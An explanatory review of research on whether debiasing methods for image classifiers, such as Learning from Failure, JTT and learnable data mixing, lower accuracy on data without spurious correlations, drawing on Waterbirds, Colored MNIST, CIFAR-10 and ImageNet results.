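# Does debiasing reduce accuracy when the data contain no spurious correlation? The evidence, with ImageNet as the main case

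## Spurious correlations, debiasing methods and the accuracy they are judged by

An image classifier learns to label pictures from a training set of labelled examples, and it will use anything in those examples that predicts the label. A statistical link between a feature and the label is a spurious correlation if it holds in the training data but there is no reason to expect it to hold where people will use the model. Debiasing, or mitigation, is any change to the data, the training or the finished model that aims to reduce reliance on such a link. Researchers test debiasing methods almost entirely on datasets they built or chose for having a strong spurious correlation. Someone training a classifier for practical use often does not know whether the data contain one, so it matters how debiasing affects accuracy when there is none. Researchers disagree about this effect.

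The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The bird is the core feature, which determines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. The background is the spurious feature. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" whenever the picture contains water has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on the spurious correlation. The shortcut works on bias-aligned examples, such as a gull over the sea, and fails on bias-conflicting ones, such as a gull in a field. Each combination of label and background forms a group, so Waterbirds has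 four groups.

Every Waterbirds image has either a land or a water background. In natural data, however, some examples contain no biased feature. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) add a category for these in *Rethinking Debiasing* and call them bias-neutral.

### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to make the average loss, a measure of error, over the training examples as small as possible. Each example counts equally in that average, so 56 images out of 4,795 carry little weight, and the model can lower its loss on almost all the images by relying on a background that agrees with the label 95% of the time.

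*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works this out exactly for a simple linear classifier. One core feature and several shortcuts each agree with the label with some probability ρ, independently of one another given the label. Logistic regression then gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds, log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). A background with ρ = 0.95 gets a weight of 2.94 and a core feature with ρ = 0.98 gets 3.89, so the core feature determines the prediction when the two conflict. If there is a second shortcut as strong as the first, such as an object that usually appears beside the bird, the two shortcuts have a combined weight of 5.89, which exceeds the core feature's 3.89. The classifier then fails whenever both shortcuts indicate the wrong label, even if the bird is clearly visible.

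Deep networks also learn some features sooner than others. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images had the colour typical of their digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour instead, with an equally strong correlation, scored 99.97%. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so a network learning shape can come to rely on colour, but a network learning colour does not come to rely on shape. Nam and colleagues call the bias towards colour malignant and the bias towards shape benign. When the bias is malignant, the loss on bias-aligned examples drops towards zero early in training, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and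 falls only later. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), classes this as simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit simple patterns first and sometimes ignore more complex ones that would predict better.

### Three ways to score the same classifier

In an invented example, two classifiers, one trained with ERM and one debiased, are tested on 1,000 bird photographs drawn in the same way as the training data.

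| Group | Photographs | Correct, ERM | Correct, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 (99%) | 658 (94%) |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 25 (50%) | 45 (90%) |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 190 (95%) | 188 (94%) |

In-distribution accuracy is the share of all these photographs that the classifier gets right, so large groups dominate it. ERM scores 94.8% (948 of 1,000) and the debiased model 93.6%. Balanced-test accuracy gives each group the same weight, as if the test set held equally many photographs of each. ERM scores (99 + 80 + 50 + 95) / 4 = 81%, and the debiased model 92%. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group the model handles worst, which is 50% for ERM and 90% for the debiased model. Debiasing lowers the first measure by 1.2 points but raises the second by 11 and the third by 40, so a report that accuracy fell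 is hard to interpret unless it names the measure. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be similarly wide in real data. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy for ERM and 60.0% on the worst group.

Papers use different names for these measures. Nam and colleagues call a group-balanced test set "unbiased". *Change is Hard* (2023) calls accuracy on such a set "adjusted accuracy" and uses "balanced accuracy" for the average over classes, which is a much weaker check. ERM's class average in the table is 91.9% because most images in each class still have matching backgrounds.

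Worst-group accuracy is also hard to interpret when there are several cues. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset, in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. This makes eight groups, and accuracy is normally lowest in those where both cues point to the wrong type, so one cannot tell from worst-group accuracy which cue caused the errors. The paper therefore reports a separate gap for each cue, which is how far accuracy falls below the in-distribution level when only that cue is unusual. More generally, a shortcut gap is the change in accuracy when one alters a single suspected cue, such as a background or a watermark.

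All of these measures except in-distribution accuracy require someone to have identified a spurious feature. If none exists, the only groups are the classes, and worst-group accuracy becomes worst-class accuracy, as *Change is Hard* points out. No group's accuracy then suffers from a spurious correlation, and the effect of debiasing appears mainly in in-distribution accuracy.

### Debiasing methods by the information they need

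The most demanding methods require a group label for every training example. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimises the average loss on the worst group instead of the average loss over all examples. On its own it has limited benefit, because a large network can fit every training image, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost no difference between groups to correct. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the perfect fit, Group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 21.3% for ERM under the same penalty.

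Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a small extra dataset. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network with ERM, keep its features fixed, and refit the final classification layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. They had good reason to think this would be enough, because their ERM network scored 73.8% on the worst Waterbirds group but 93.7% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Group labels are expensive, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) treats methods that use them as an upper bound for methods that don't.

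In targeted augmentation, the practitioner trains on altered copies of the images in which the suspected cue is no longer correlated with the label. The alterations include swapping backgrounds, repainting textures by style transfer and adding watermarks at random. The practitioner has to identify the type of shortcut but doesn't have to label individual images. Alavi describes a growing line of work that automates this step, with generative models proposing edits and a second model checking that each edit leaves the label-relevant content unchanged. The second model sometimes misses an edit that changes this content, and the classifier then trains on an image with the wrong label.

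Other methods try to work without a description of the shortcut. They usually train an auxiliary biased model, which is meant to pick up the shortcut, and use its mistakes to guide debiasing.

- Learning from Failure (LfF), by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that exaggerates the pull of easy examples, and the second gives extra weight to the examples on which the first does badly.
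- Just Train Twice (JTT) is simpler. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train an ordinary model briefly, collect the training examples it misclassifies, and train a new model on data that repeat those examples many times. Over four datasets with known spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.2 points on average and average accuracy fell by 4.2.
- Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, starts from a trained reference model. It splits the training data into two parts so that the link between the model's features and the label differs as much as possible between them, then hands the parts to Group DRO or a similar method as if they were known groups.
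- Debiasing Alternate Networks (DebiAN), from Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, has a "discoverer" network that divides the examples of a class into two sets on which the classifier's confidence in the right label differs most. The classifier then gives more weight to the set where it does worse, and the two networks take turns throughout training.

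Liu and colleagues found that JTT and similar methods still need a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. Alavi restates an earlier result that two causal accounts can produce identical training data and still disagree about which feature is stable, so the training data alone cannot identify a shortcut. The methods therefore assume that whatever the helper model learns easily is the shortcut, and that whatever it gets wrong conflicts with the shortcut. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns that these signals may reflect ordinary difficulty or noise instead. EIIL also depends on an assumption about its reference model. Creager and colleagues prove that if this model relies on the spurious feature alone, the most informative way to split the data is by whether that feature agrees with the label. This guarantee no longer holds when the model uses a mixture of core and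 spurious features.

### What "no spurious correlation" can mean

An ERM classifier can score high in-distribution whether or not the data contain a spurious correlation. If they contain none, any accuracy that debiasing removes is simply lost. If they contain one that nobody has noticed, a test set drawn like the training set will hide it, and a lower score after debiasing may come with better performance on data that nobody has tested. A spurious correlation may also do no harm on the test data, either because the bias is benign and the network never relies on it, or because the test data contain the same correlation and the shortcut gives right answers. In the latter case, removing the shortcut lowers the test score and brings no benefit until conditions change. As Alavi makes explicit, if the core feature is an imperfect guide to the label, the shortcuts carry information that the core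 feature lacks, so robustness lowers in-distribution accuracy.

These cases differ by degree. Kuang and colleagues measure the magnitude of a bias by how far the mix of labels among examples with a given feature diverges from the mix in the whole dataset. Its prevalence is the share of examples that contain any feature above a chosen magnitude. At a threshold of 0.1, the usual debiasing benchmarks have a prevalence of 1, compared with 0.08 for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 0.15 for the link between race and risk level in COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk scores. Kuang and colleagues conclude that people applying a debiasing method should not assume the dataset is biased. Judging by these figures, Waterbirds seems to be an extreme case, but each figure covers only one attribute that earlier researchers already suspected, and other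 cues in the same data could be stronger.

The word "spurious" has no settled meaning. In statistics it means non-causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, so the correlation between them is spurious, but brightness would still predict the tide fairly well. In 65 works on machine learning, they found researchers applying four other tests: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a human would use it, and whether it causes harm.

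The tests can give different results for the same correlation. The image collection ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and most of its photographs show an angler holding the catch. The angler is not part of the fish, so the correlation between anglers and the tench label is spurious by the test of relevance, but it still helps predict the label in any test set collected the same way. The test of generalisation is the one that matters for accuracy, and it can't be applied until someone specifies where the model has to work. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely do so, and that requiring generalisation to every possible distribution would make every correlation spurious.

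### ImageNet and the three views

ImageNet, in its usual form, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and it is the most popular benchmark in computer vision. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model ranks the correct class first. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.1%. No one designed ImageNet around a shortcut, which makes it an obvious place to test whether debiasing reduces accuracy on ordinary data. It also has no shortcut labels, so researchers cannot run Group DRO on it or compute worst-group accuracy as they do on Waterbirds. Instead, they use top-1 accuracy and measure shortcut gaps for the cues they suspect.

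The literature supports three positions on whether debiasing reduces accuracy when the data contain no spurious correlation. The first is that it does, because a method that looks for a shortcut where there is none will emphasise examples that are merely hard or mislabelled. The failures that Kuang and colleagues report on weakly biased data suggest this. The second is that a well-made method does no harm, and Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, report that theirs improves accuracy even on apparently unbiased datasets. The third is that ImageNet does contain a spurious correlation, since Li and colleagues, the UrbanCars team, found that nearly every modern vision model relies on a watermark as a shortcut.

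## The view that debiasing costs accuracy on shortcut-free data

The evidence that debiasing reduces accuracy on shortcut-free data comes mostly from methods that train an auxiliary biased model. Someone unsure whether a dataset contains a shortcut is likely to try them, since they need no description of the shortcut. These methods train the main model with more emphasis on the examples that the auxiliary model gets wrong. If there is no shortcut, the auxiliary model still misclassifies pictures that are blurred, unusual or wrongly labelled, so the main model's training emphasises those.

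Nam and colleagues, who designed Learning from Failure (LfF), acknowledge that someone still has to judge whether the data contain the kind of bias they describe, one that is easier to learn than the task itself. A practitioner who can't make that judgement has no assurance that LfF will help. Those who hold the view in this section go further and predict that LfF will reduce accuracy when the data contain no such bias.

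### How the helper misdirects training

LfF trains its two networks at the same time. The helper minimises a loss called generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q) / q, where p is the probability it gives to the labelled class and q is 0.7. The gradient of this loss, which determines how strongly an example changes the network, equals p^q times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. An example therefore keeps 93% of its usual influence when the helper gives its label a probability of 0.9, and 20% when the probability is 0.1. As a result, the helper learns mainly from the examples it fits easily early in training.

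The main model uses ordinary cross-entropy, but LfF multiplies the loss on each example by a weight:

W = CE_b / (CE_d + CE_b)

Here CE_b is the helper's loss on the example and CE_d is the main model's. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the label. It is 0.05 when that probability is 95%, and about 3 when it is 5%. Some invented losses show how the weight behaves:

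| Example | CE_b | CE_d | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut present, bias-aligned | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Shortcut present, bias-conflicting | 4 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| No shortcut, typical | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| No shortcut, hard or mislabelled | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

When the data contain a shortcut, the weights work as Nam and colleagues intended. The helper uses the water to classify the gull over the sea correctly but misclassifies the gull in the field. The gull in the field therefore gets about ten times the weight of the gull over the sea, and the main model has to learn what a gull looks like. When there is no shortcut, only the core feature predicts the label, so the helper learns that feature. Its loss on typical examples becomes low, so LfF gives them a weight of 0.09 even though they are the best guide to the class, while examples that both networks misclassify get 0.5.

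The effect on training can be large even if few examples are bad. If there are 99 typical examples and one mislabelled one, with the losses in the table, the mislabelled example contributes 3 of a total loss of 52.5, or 6%, in ordinary training. With LfF's weights, it contributes 1.5 of 6, or 25%.

This outcome depends on the helper being ahead of the main model on typical examples. The formula gives a weight of 0.5 whenever the two losses are equal, so if both networks learned at the same pace, every example would have the same weight and LfF would amount to ordinary training. The helper tends to get ahead because its loss function favours easy examples, and the formula then makes it hard for the main model to catch up. The weighted loss on an example, CE_b × CE_d / (CE_b + CE_d), is always smaller than CE_b, so a typical example with a helper loss of 0.05 always contributes less than 0.05,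 however badly the main model handles it. Ordinary training strongly corrects a model that fits typical examples poorly, because its loss on them is large, whereas LfF gives those examples less weight as the main model's fit gets worse.

Nam and colleagues' own experiments support part of this account. They replaced the helper's special loss with ordinary cross-entropy on the coloured digits with 99% bias-aligned images. Their learning curves show that a network trained this way learns something about the digits as well as the colours. LfF with that helper scored 49.9% on the unbiased test images, no better than ERM's 50.3%, whereas LfF with the original helper scored 74.0%. So even when the data contain a strong shortcut, a helper that learns some of the core feature can remove the whole benefit. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reports that, on test data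 without the correlation, the original helper scores higher than a helper trained with explicit labels for the bias, which suggests that the original also uses the core feature to some extent.

On the coloured digits, LfF's advantage over ERM also shrinks as the shortcut weakens, from 28 points when 99.5% of the training images are bias-aligned to 18 points at 98% and 8 points at 95%. Nam and colleagues did not test weaker correlations. Extending the trend would suggest that LfF would eventually do worse than ERM, but on their photograph data the gain did not shrink. It was 14 points at 99.5% and 15 at 95%.

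### Accuracy on unbiased and weakly biased data

Kuang and colleagues tested the prediction directly, using versions of two standard datasets in which they controlled how strongly an irrelevant feature predicts the label. Colored MNIST again consists of handwritten digits, here on coloured backgrounds. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the task is to name the object in a small photograph, and the irrelevant feature is the type of image damage, such as blur or fog. Both datasets have ten classes and ten values of the irrelevant feature, so when Colored MNIST has no correlation, each colour appears in 10% of the images of each digit.

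They compared ERM with LfF, DisEnt, and versions of both that add BiasEnsemble. DisEnt tries to separate core from spurious features inside the network, then recombines them across images to create artificial bias-conflicting examples. It weights examples with the same formula as LfF. BiasEnsemble, which comes from *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, first trains several biased models and uses them to remove suspected bias-conflicting examples from the helper's training data. All methods used a small fully connected network for the digits and a ResNet-18, a modest image network, for the photographs. Each figure is an average of three runs.

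With no correlation in the training data, ERM scored 94.14% on Colored MNIST, while LfF scored 70.19% and DisEnt 75.24%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the three methods scored 67.91%, 52.04% and 58.50%. Adding BiasEnsemble raised LfF to 84.14% on Colored MNIST but only to 55.64% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The drops from ERM range from 9 to 24 points, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 3.4, so chance does not explain them. Losing a useful shortcut does not explain them either, because colour and image corruption did not predict the label in the training or test images.

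Kuang and colleagues also trained the methods on three biased distributions:

- **Weak correlation throughout.** Each colour goes with its own digit 50% of the time.
- **One strong correlation.** A single colour goes with its digit 98% of the time, and the other nine have no strong link to any digit. Most examples are therefore bias-neutral.
- **Strong correlation throughout.** All ten colours go with their digits 98% of the time, as in the usual benchmarks.

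They classify the weak correlation and the single strong one as low-prevalence bias, which they consider closer to natural data. The table shows average accuracy on a balanced test set, with accuracy on bias-conflicting examples in brackets.

| Training data | ERM | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, weak throughout | 91.7 (91.1) | 69.7 (68.4) | 74.9 (73.9) |
| Colored MNIST, one strong | 89.8 (85.2) | 63.3 (58.0) | 72.2 (66.5) |
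| Colored MNIST, strong throughout | 53.4 (48.5) | 64.6 (65.6) | 67.4 (68.3) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weak throughout | 64.3 (62.5) | 55.4 (55.0) | 56.1 (55.5) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, one strong | 65.1 (55.9) | 54.1 (47.7) | 54.5 (52.5) |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, strong throughout | 35.4 (29.4) | 39.0 (35.3) | 39.5 (36.0) |

Debiasing helps when the correlation is strong throughout and hurts in the other cases. In the low-prevalence cases, it lowers average accuracy without improving robustness, since accuracy also falls on the bias-conflicting examples the methods are meant to help. The same is true of the BiasEnsemble variants. Across four methods, two datasets and two kinds of low-prevalence bias, average accuracy and bias-conflicting accuracy were both lower than ERM's in all sixteen comparisons.

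Debiasing seems to reduce accuracy most on bias-neutral examples. On Colored MNIST with one strong correlation, ERM got 90.3% of them right and LfF 63.7%. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that existing methods gave these examples little weight. Their explanation is that a helper learns a shortcut partly because it is easy and partly because bias-aligned examples dominate the data. When bias-neutral examples dominate instead, the helper trains mostly on them, learns the core feature and ends up with a low loss on them. The weighting formula assumes that a low loss indicates the shortcut, so it gives them little weight. In another Colored MNIST experiment, LfF's accuracy generally rose as more of the colours became biased, which fits this explanation.

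Some of the lost accuracy may have other causes, however. Kuang and colleagues ran the competing methods with the default settings from the original papers, which the methods' designers had chosen for strongly biased data. A practitioner with a validation set would notice a drop of 24 points and could change the settings or abandon the method. In the same study, LfF also did worse than ERM on Waterbirds (50.0% against 56.5%), where the shortcut is very strong, so the absence of a shortcut can't explain that failure.

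Results on natural text are more mixed. Kuang and colleagues tried Just Train Twice (JTT) on MultiNLI, where models judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The known spurious feature is the presence of negation words. JTT lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 50.9% to 59.5% and reduced the average by less than one point. The effect therefore varies with the data, but both datasets contain a known spurious correlation, so these results do not measure how JTT affects accuracy when there is none.

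### Destroying the core feature before training the helper

If the problem is that the helper learns the core feature, one remedy is to hide that feature from it. Kuang and colleagues do this with Debias in Destruction (DiD), which cuts each training image into square patches and shuffles them. Shuffling breaks up the shape of a digit or object but leaves colour and blur mostly intact. Only the helper trains on the shuffled images, while the main model still trains on the originals, with weights from the same formula.

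On unbiased digits, a helper trained this way has almost nothing to learn. If it can only guess among ten classes, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. A typical image on which the main model has a loss of 0.5 then gets a weight of 2.3 / 2.8 = 0.82, and a mislabelled image with a loss of 3 gets 2.3 / 5.3 = 0.43. In the earlier example of 99 typical images and one mislabelled image, the mislabelled image's share of the total loss falls from 25% to about 3%, which is lower than in ordinary training.

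DiD raised LfF from 70.19% to 93.18% on unbiased Colored MNIST, within a point of ERM, and raised DisEnt to 92.24%. It recovered less accuracy on unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, where LfF rose from 52.04% to 57.29%, still more than ten points below ERM, and DisEnt rose from 58.50% to 64.58%. Kuang and colleagues attribute the difference to the texture and colour of photographed objects, which survive in the shuffled patches and let the helper still learn part of the core feature. A digit has only its shape, which shuffling destroys.

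The recovery also depends heavily on how one destroys the feature. Kuang and colleagues tried nine settings for LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one strong correlation, where LfF alone averaged 54.2% accuracy. Shuffling patches of size 8 raised this to 63.1%. None of the other eight settings, which included smaller and larger patches, shuffled pixels and a blanked-out centre, raised it above 55.8%. Someone who doesn't know whether the data contain a shortcut would have to find the right setting without a balanced test set to guide the search.

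DiD keeps the benefit of debiasing on data with strong correlation throughout, where it raised the average accuracy of LfF and DisEnt by 2.5 to 3.4 points. This supports the diagnosis, because DiD changes only what the helper can learn. But the practitioner must know the core feature and have a transformation that destroys it while leaving the shortcut intact. Kuang and colleagues shuffled the words for text, and removed the colour from photographs of faces when the task was to recognise hair colour. It is much less clear what to destroy in a dataset with many kinds of object that differ in shape, texture and colour.

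### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Nam and colleagues themselves note that networks fit random labels late in training, as they do bias-conflicting examples. A method that looks for whatever the helper has failed to learn will therefore find mislabeled examples as well as bias-conflicting ones. *SelecMix* (2022), which proposes a method based on mixing pairs of images, makes the same point about any method that has to identify bias-conflicting examples.

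In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) tested debiasing on data where colour was a reliable guide to the digit. They gave every image of a given digit the same colour, then replaced 1% of the labels with random ones. The test images had the same colours and the same proportion of random labels, so no classifier could be expected to score much above 99%. Ordinary training scored 99.2%, while LfF scored 63.9%. LfF's training collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered. Its best result came at the very start, before the mislabelled images had gained much weight. The data contained no true bias-conflicting examples, so the mislabelled images were the main ones LfF could emphasise.

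The other helper-based methods in that experiment, JTT and DisEnt, did not collapse, scoring 99.3% and 99.1% respectively. These results weigh against generalizing from LfF to all such methods, particularly since DisEnt uses the same weighting formula as LfF. The formula creates a risk of failure, but other parts of the method seem to determine whether training fails.

With more label noise, more methods lose accuracy. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, used coloured digits of which 1% were bias-conflicting and 10% had randomly assigned labels. On test images with no correlation, ERM scored 39.2%, LfF 29.9%, DisEnt 31.5% and Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) 24.5%. Only JTT beat ERM, scoring 63.2%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the same proportions, all four methods scored below ERM, though LfF was less than a point behind. They also tested photographs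 of faces in which age correlated with gender, again with 10% noise. LfF scored 54.4% and ERM 71.4%, with JTT about a point below ERM.

Ahn and Yun trace the failures to the use of the given label. LfF and DisEnt compute their weights from the loss on that label, and JTT selects examples whose label differs from the model's prediction. They call this label-based debiasing and compare it with a label-free alternative, which weights each example by the entropy of the helper's prediction. Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is and doesn't depend on the label. Suppose an image of a camel is mislabelled as a horse, and the helper gives it a 98% probability of being a camel and 2% of being a horse. The loss on the given label is 3.9, so a label-based method emphasises the image. The entropy is about 0.1, compared with 0.69 for an even split, so a label-free method gives the image little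 weight. When Ahn and Yun plotted the scores, the label-based ones failed to separate correctly labelled bias-conflicting examples from mislabelled bias-aligned ones. The entropy scores separated bias-conflicting from bias-aligned examples whether or not their labels were right.

Cleaning the labels first does not solve the problem. The standard cleaning algorithms that Ahn and Yun tried removed most of the wrong labels, but they also discarded many of the bias-conflicting examples, since these too are difficult to learn. Their own method, DENEB, reverses the order:

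1. It trains the helper on examples that look both bias-aligned and correctly labelled, which it picks out by their low loss.
2. It samples training examples in proportion to the entropy of the helper's predictions.
3. It trains the final model on these samples with a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

DENEB scored 91.8% on the noisy coloured digits and 75.2% on the faces. On the noisy version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples, it beat ERM by only 0.6 points. Ahn and Yun tested it only on data with a strong shortcut, so these results don't show that it would preserve accuracy on data without one. Weighting by entropy would keep a clear picture with a wrong label from gaining weight, but a blurred or ambiguous picture would still gain weight.

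### How far these results carry over to ImageNet

The weighting formula works the same way on a thousand classes as on ten. ImageNet contains hard images and probably mislabelled ones. Duboudin and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in common vision datasets are wrong on average, over three times the rate at which LfF collapsed in their experiment. If ImageNet had no shortcut, LfF would have plenty of uninformative examples to emphasise. Shuffling patches would probably not fix this, because ImageNet's classes differ in texture and colour as well as shape, like those of Corrupted CIFAR-10, where DiD recovered only a third of what LfF had lost.

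The size of the drop in accuracy is much harder to extrapolate to ImageNet. Kuang and colleagues measured it with small networks trained from scratch on small images. Their ERM baseline may also have been weak. It scored 67.9% on the unbiased photographs, whereas Nam and colleagues reached 80.0% on an unbiased version of the same benchmark with a different small network and longer training. The drop also depends on how far the helper's loss falls below the main model's. With a thousand classes to learn, the helper might still have a loss of 1.0 on a typical image when the main model has 1.2. The weight would then be 0.45, close to the 0.5 given to an example that neither model can learn, and training would differ little from ERM. Experiments on digits can't show how large the gap between the two models would be on ImageNet.

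A result on larger photographs points the other way. Duboudin and colleagues applied LfF to about 1,700 pictures of people climbing, diving or doing other activities in their usual settings, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. On held-out pictures of the same kind, LfF scored 97.4% and ordinary training 97.5%. On pictures in unusual settings, LfF scored 54.3% and ordinary training 49.1%. These data contain a shortcut, and the held-out set had only 300 images, but the result shows that a helper-based method can leave in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged, at least when the network starts with good features.

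The argument applies only to methods that use a helper model's mistakes or uncertainty to determine what to emphasise. Targeted augmentation and last-layer retraining with group labels do not use a helper model, so Kuang and colleagues' results are not evidence that those methods would reduce accuracy on ImageNet.

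## The view that a well-made method does no harm on shortcut-free data

A better design might avoid LfF's failures, so they do not prove that debiasing must reduce accuracy. Morerio and colleagues argue that a usable method should score at least as well as ERM on data without a shortcut, because practitioners rarely know whether their data contain one. They expect their own method to meet this requirement. Other researchers have tested similar claims or written the requirement into their formulas.

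### Mixing easy and hard images on CIFAR-10

Ordinary CIFAR-10 contains the same kind of photographs as Corrupted CIFAR-10, without the added damage. It has no known shortcut, so Morerio and colleagues used it to test their method on apparently unbiased data.

Like LfF, the method first looks for examples that are hard for a network to classify. It trains an ordinary network and records which images the network classifies correctly after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Every five epochs, it lowers the weight of the images that the network often gets wrong, which makes them even harder to learn. Each image starts with a weight of 1 and loses 0.8 if the network got it wrong all five times, 0.4 if it was right twice, and nothing if it was right at least four times. The images that the network never classifies correctly become the suspected bias-conflicting set, and the rest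 become the suspected bias-aligned set.

On ordinary data, the first set probably contains the same unusual and mislabelled pictures that LfF emphasises, but the method uses them differently. It blends one image from each set, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportions. If a clear photograph of a dog makes up 40% of the blend and a blurred photograph of a cat makes up 60%, the target label is 40% dog and 60% cat. Every blend contains a typical picture, so the classifier still trains on typical pictures, and a wrong label makes up only part of the target.

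Morerio and colleagues tested two versions. Simple mixing draws the proportions from a fixed distribution. In learnable mixing, a small extra network sets the distribution for each pair of images. This network is trained to make the blends as hard as possible to classify, while the classifier is trained to classify them correctly. On ordinary CIFAR-10, ERM scored 92.94%, simple mixing 93.65% and learnable mixing 94.02%. Morerio and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs for this test, so chance may explain part of the gains, which are 71 and 108 more correct answers on 10,000 test images.

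The gains may also have little to do with debiasing. Mixup, a common form of regularisation, blends random pairs of training images to discourage a network from memorising them. The ERM network in this test used no mixing, and the test did not include plain Mixup for comparison. An experiment on Corrupted CIFAR-10 suggests how much mixing contributes by itself. Morerio and colleagues ran learnable mixing with their own split of the data, with the true split into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, and with a random split. The table shows accuracy on the whole test set.

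| Bias-aligned share of training data | ERM | Random split | Their split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.2 | 50.3 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| 98% | 30.2 | 40.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| 99% | 22.7 | 29.7 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| 99.5% | 17.9 | 21.5 | 43.7 | 49.0 |

A random split beat ERM by 4 to 10 points, even though it contains no information about the shortcut. Regularisation therefore seems to produce part of the gain on biased data, and could produce all of the one-point gain on ordinary CIFAR-10.

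The missing comparison with plain Mixup matters because a gain from regularisation could hide a loss from debiasing. The debiasing part lowered accuracy by half a point if ERM with plain Mixup would have reached 94.5%, and raised it by half a point if that baseline would have reached only 93.5%. The method improves on ERM without mixing in either case, but many practitioners already use some augmentation of this kind.

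The method reduces average accuracy on some datasets. On the full Waterbirds test set it scored 94.7%, compared with 97.3% for ERM. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, it scored 89.1%, compared with 95.6% for ERM. Both datasets contain a strong shortcut, so these drops in accuracy do not contradict the CIFAR-10 result.

### Penalising a feature that does not matter

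A debiasing method can also act on the features inside the network. Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, studied a method of this kind called EnD, short for "entangling and disentangling". They used Biased-MNIST, another set of digits on coloured backgrounds. EnD adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each image:

R = α × (average similarity to images with the same colour) − β × (average similarity to images of the same digit with other colours)

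Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two images' feature vectors. Minimising the penalty pushes apart the features of images that share a colour and pulls together those of images that share a digit. The settings α and β control the strength of the two effects.

Each digit in Biased-MNIST has its own default colour, which appears with probability ρ. With ten colours, ρ = 0.1 means that colour and digit are unrelated. Trained on such data, EnD scored 99.24% and ERM 99.21%. Barbano and colleagues call the result trivial, since EnD had the correct colour labels and colour did not help in recognising digits. Discouraging the network from using colour therefore did not reduce accuracy.

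Someone who does not know whether the data contain a shortcut has no such labels. For this case, Barbano and colleagues propose U-EnD, which trains an ordinary network, clusters its feature vectors, and uses the clusters in place of colour labels. If the data are unbiased, however, the network's features mainly reflect the digits, and so do the clusters. EnD then pushes apart the feature vectors of images of the same digit, which damages the core feature. Barbano and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy could then fall below the baseline.

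Barbano and colleagues simulated the problem by giving EnD the digit labels in place of the colour labels. The training data were strongly biased (ρ = 0.995), so accuracy had room to move in either direction. ERM scored 72.10% and EnD with the wrong labels scored 72.25%. EnD did no harm because neither half of its penalty had much effect. They tuned α and β on validation images in which colour and digit were unrelated, which drove α towards zero and nearly removed one half. The other half had no effect because no two images of the same digit had different "colour" labels.

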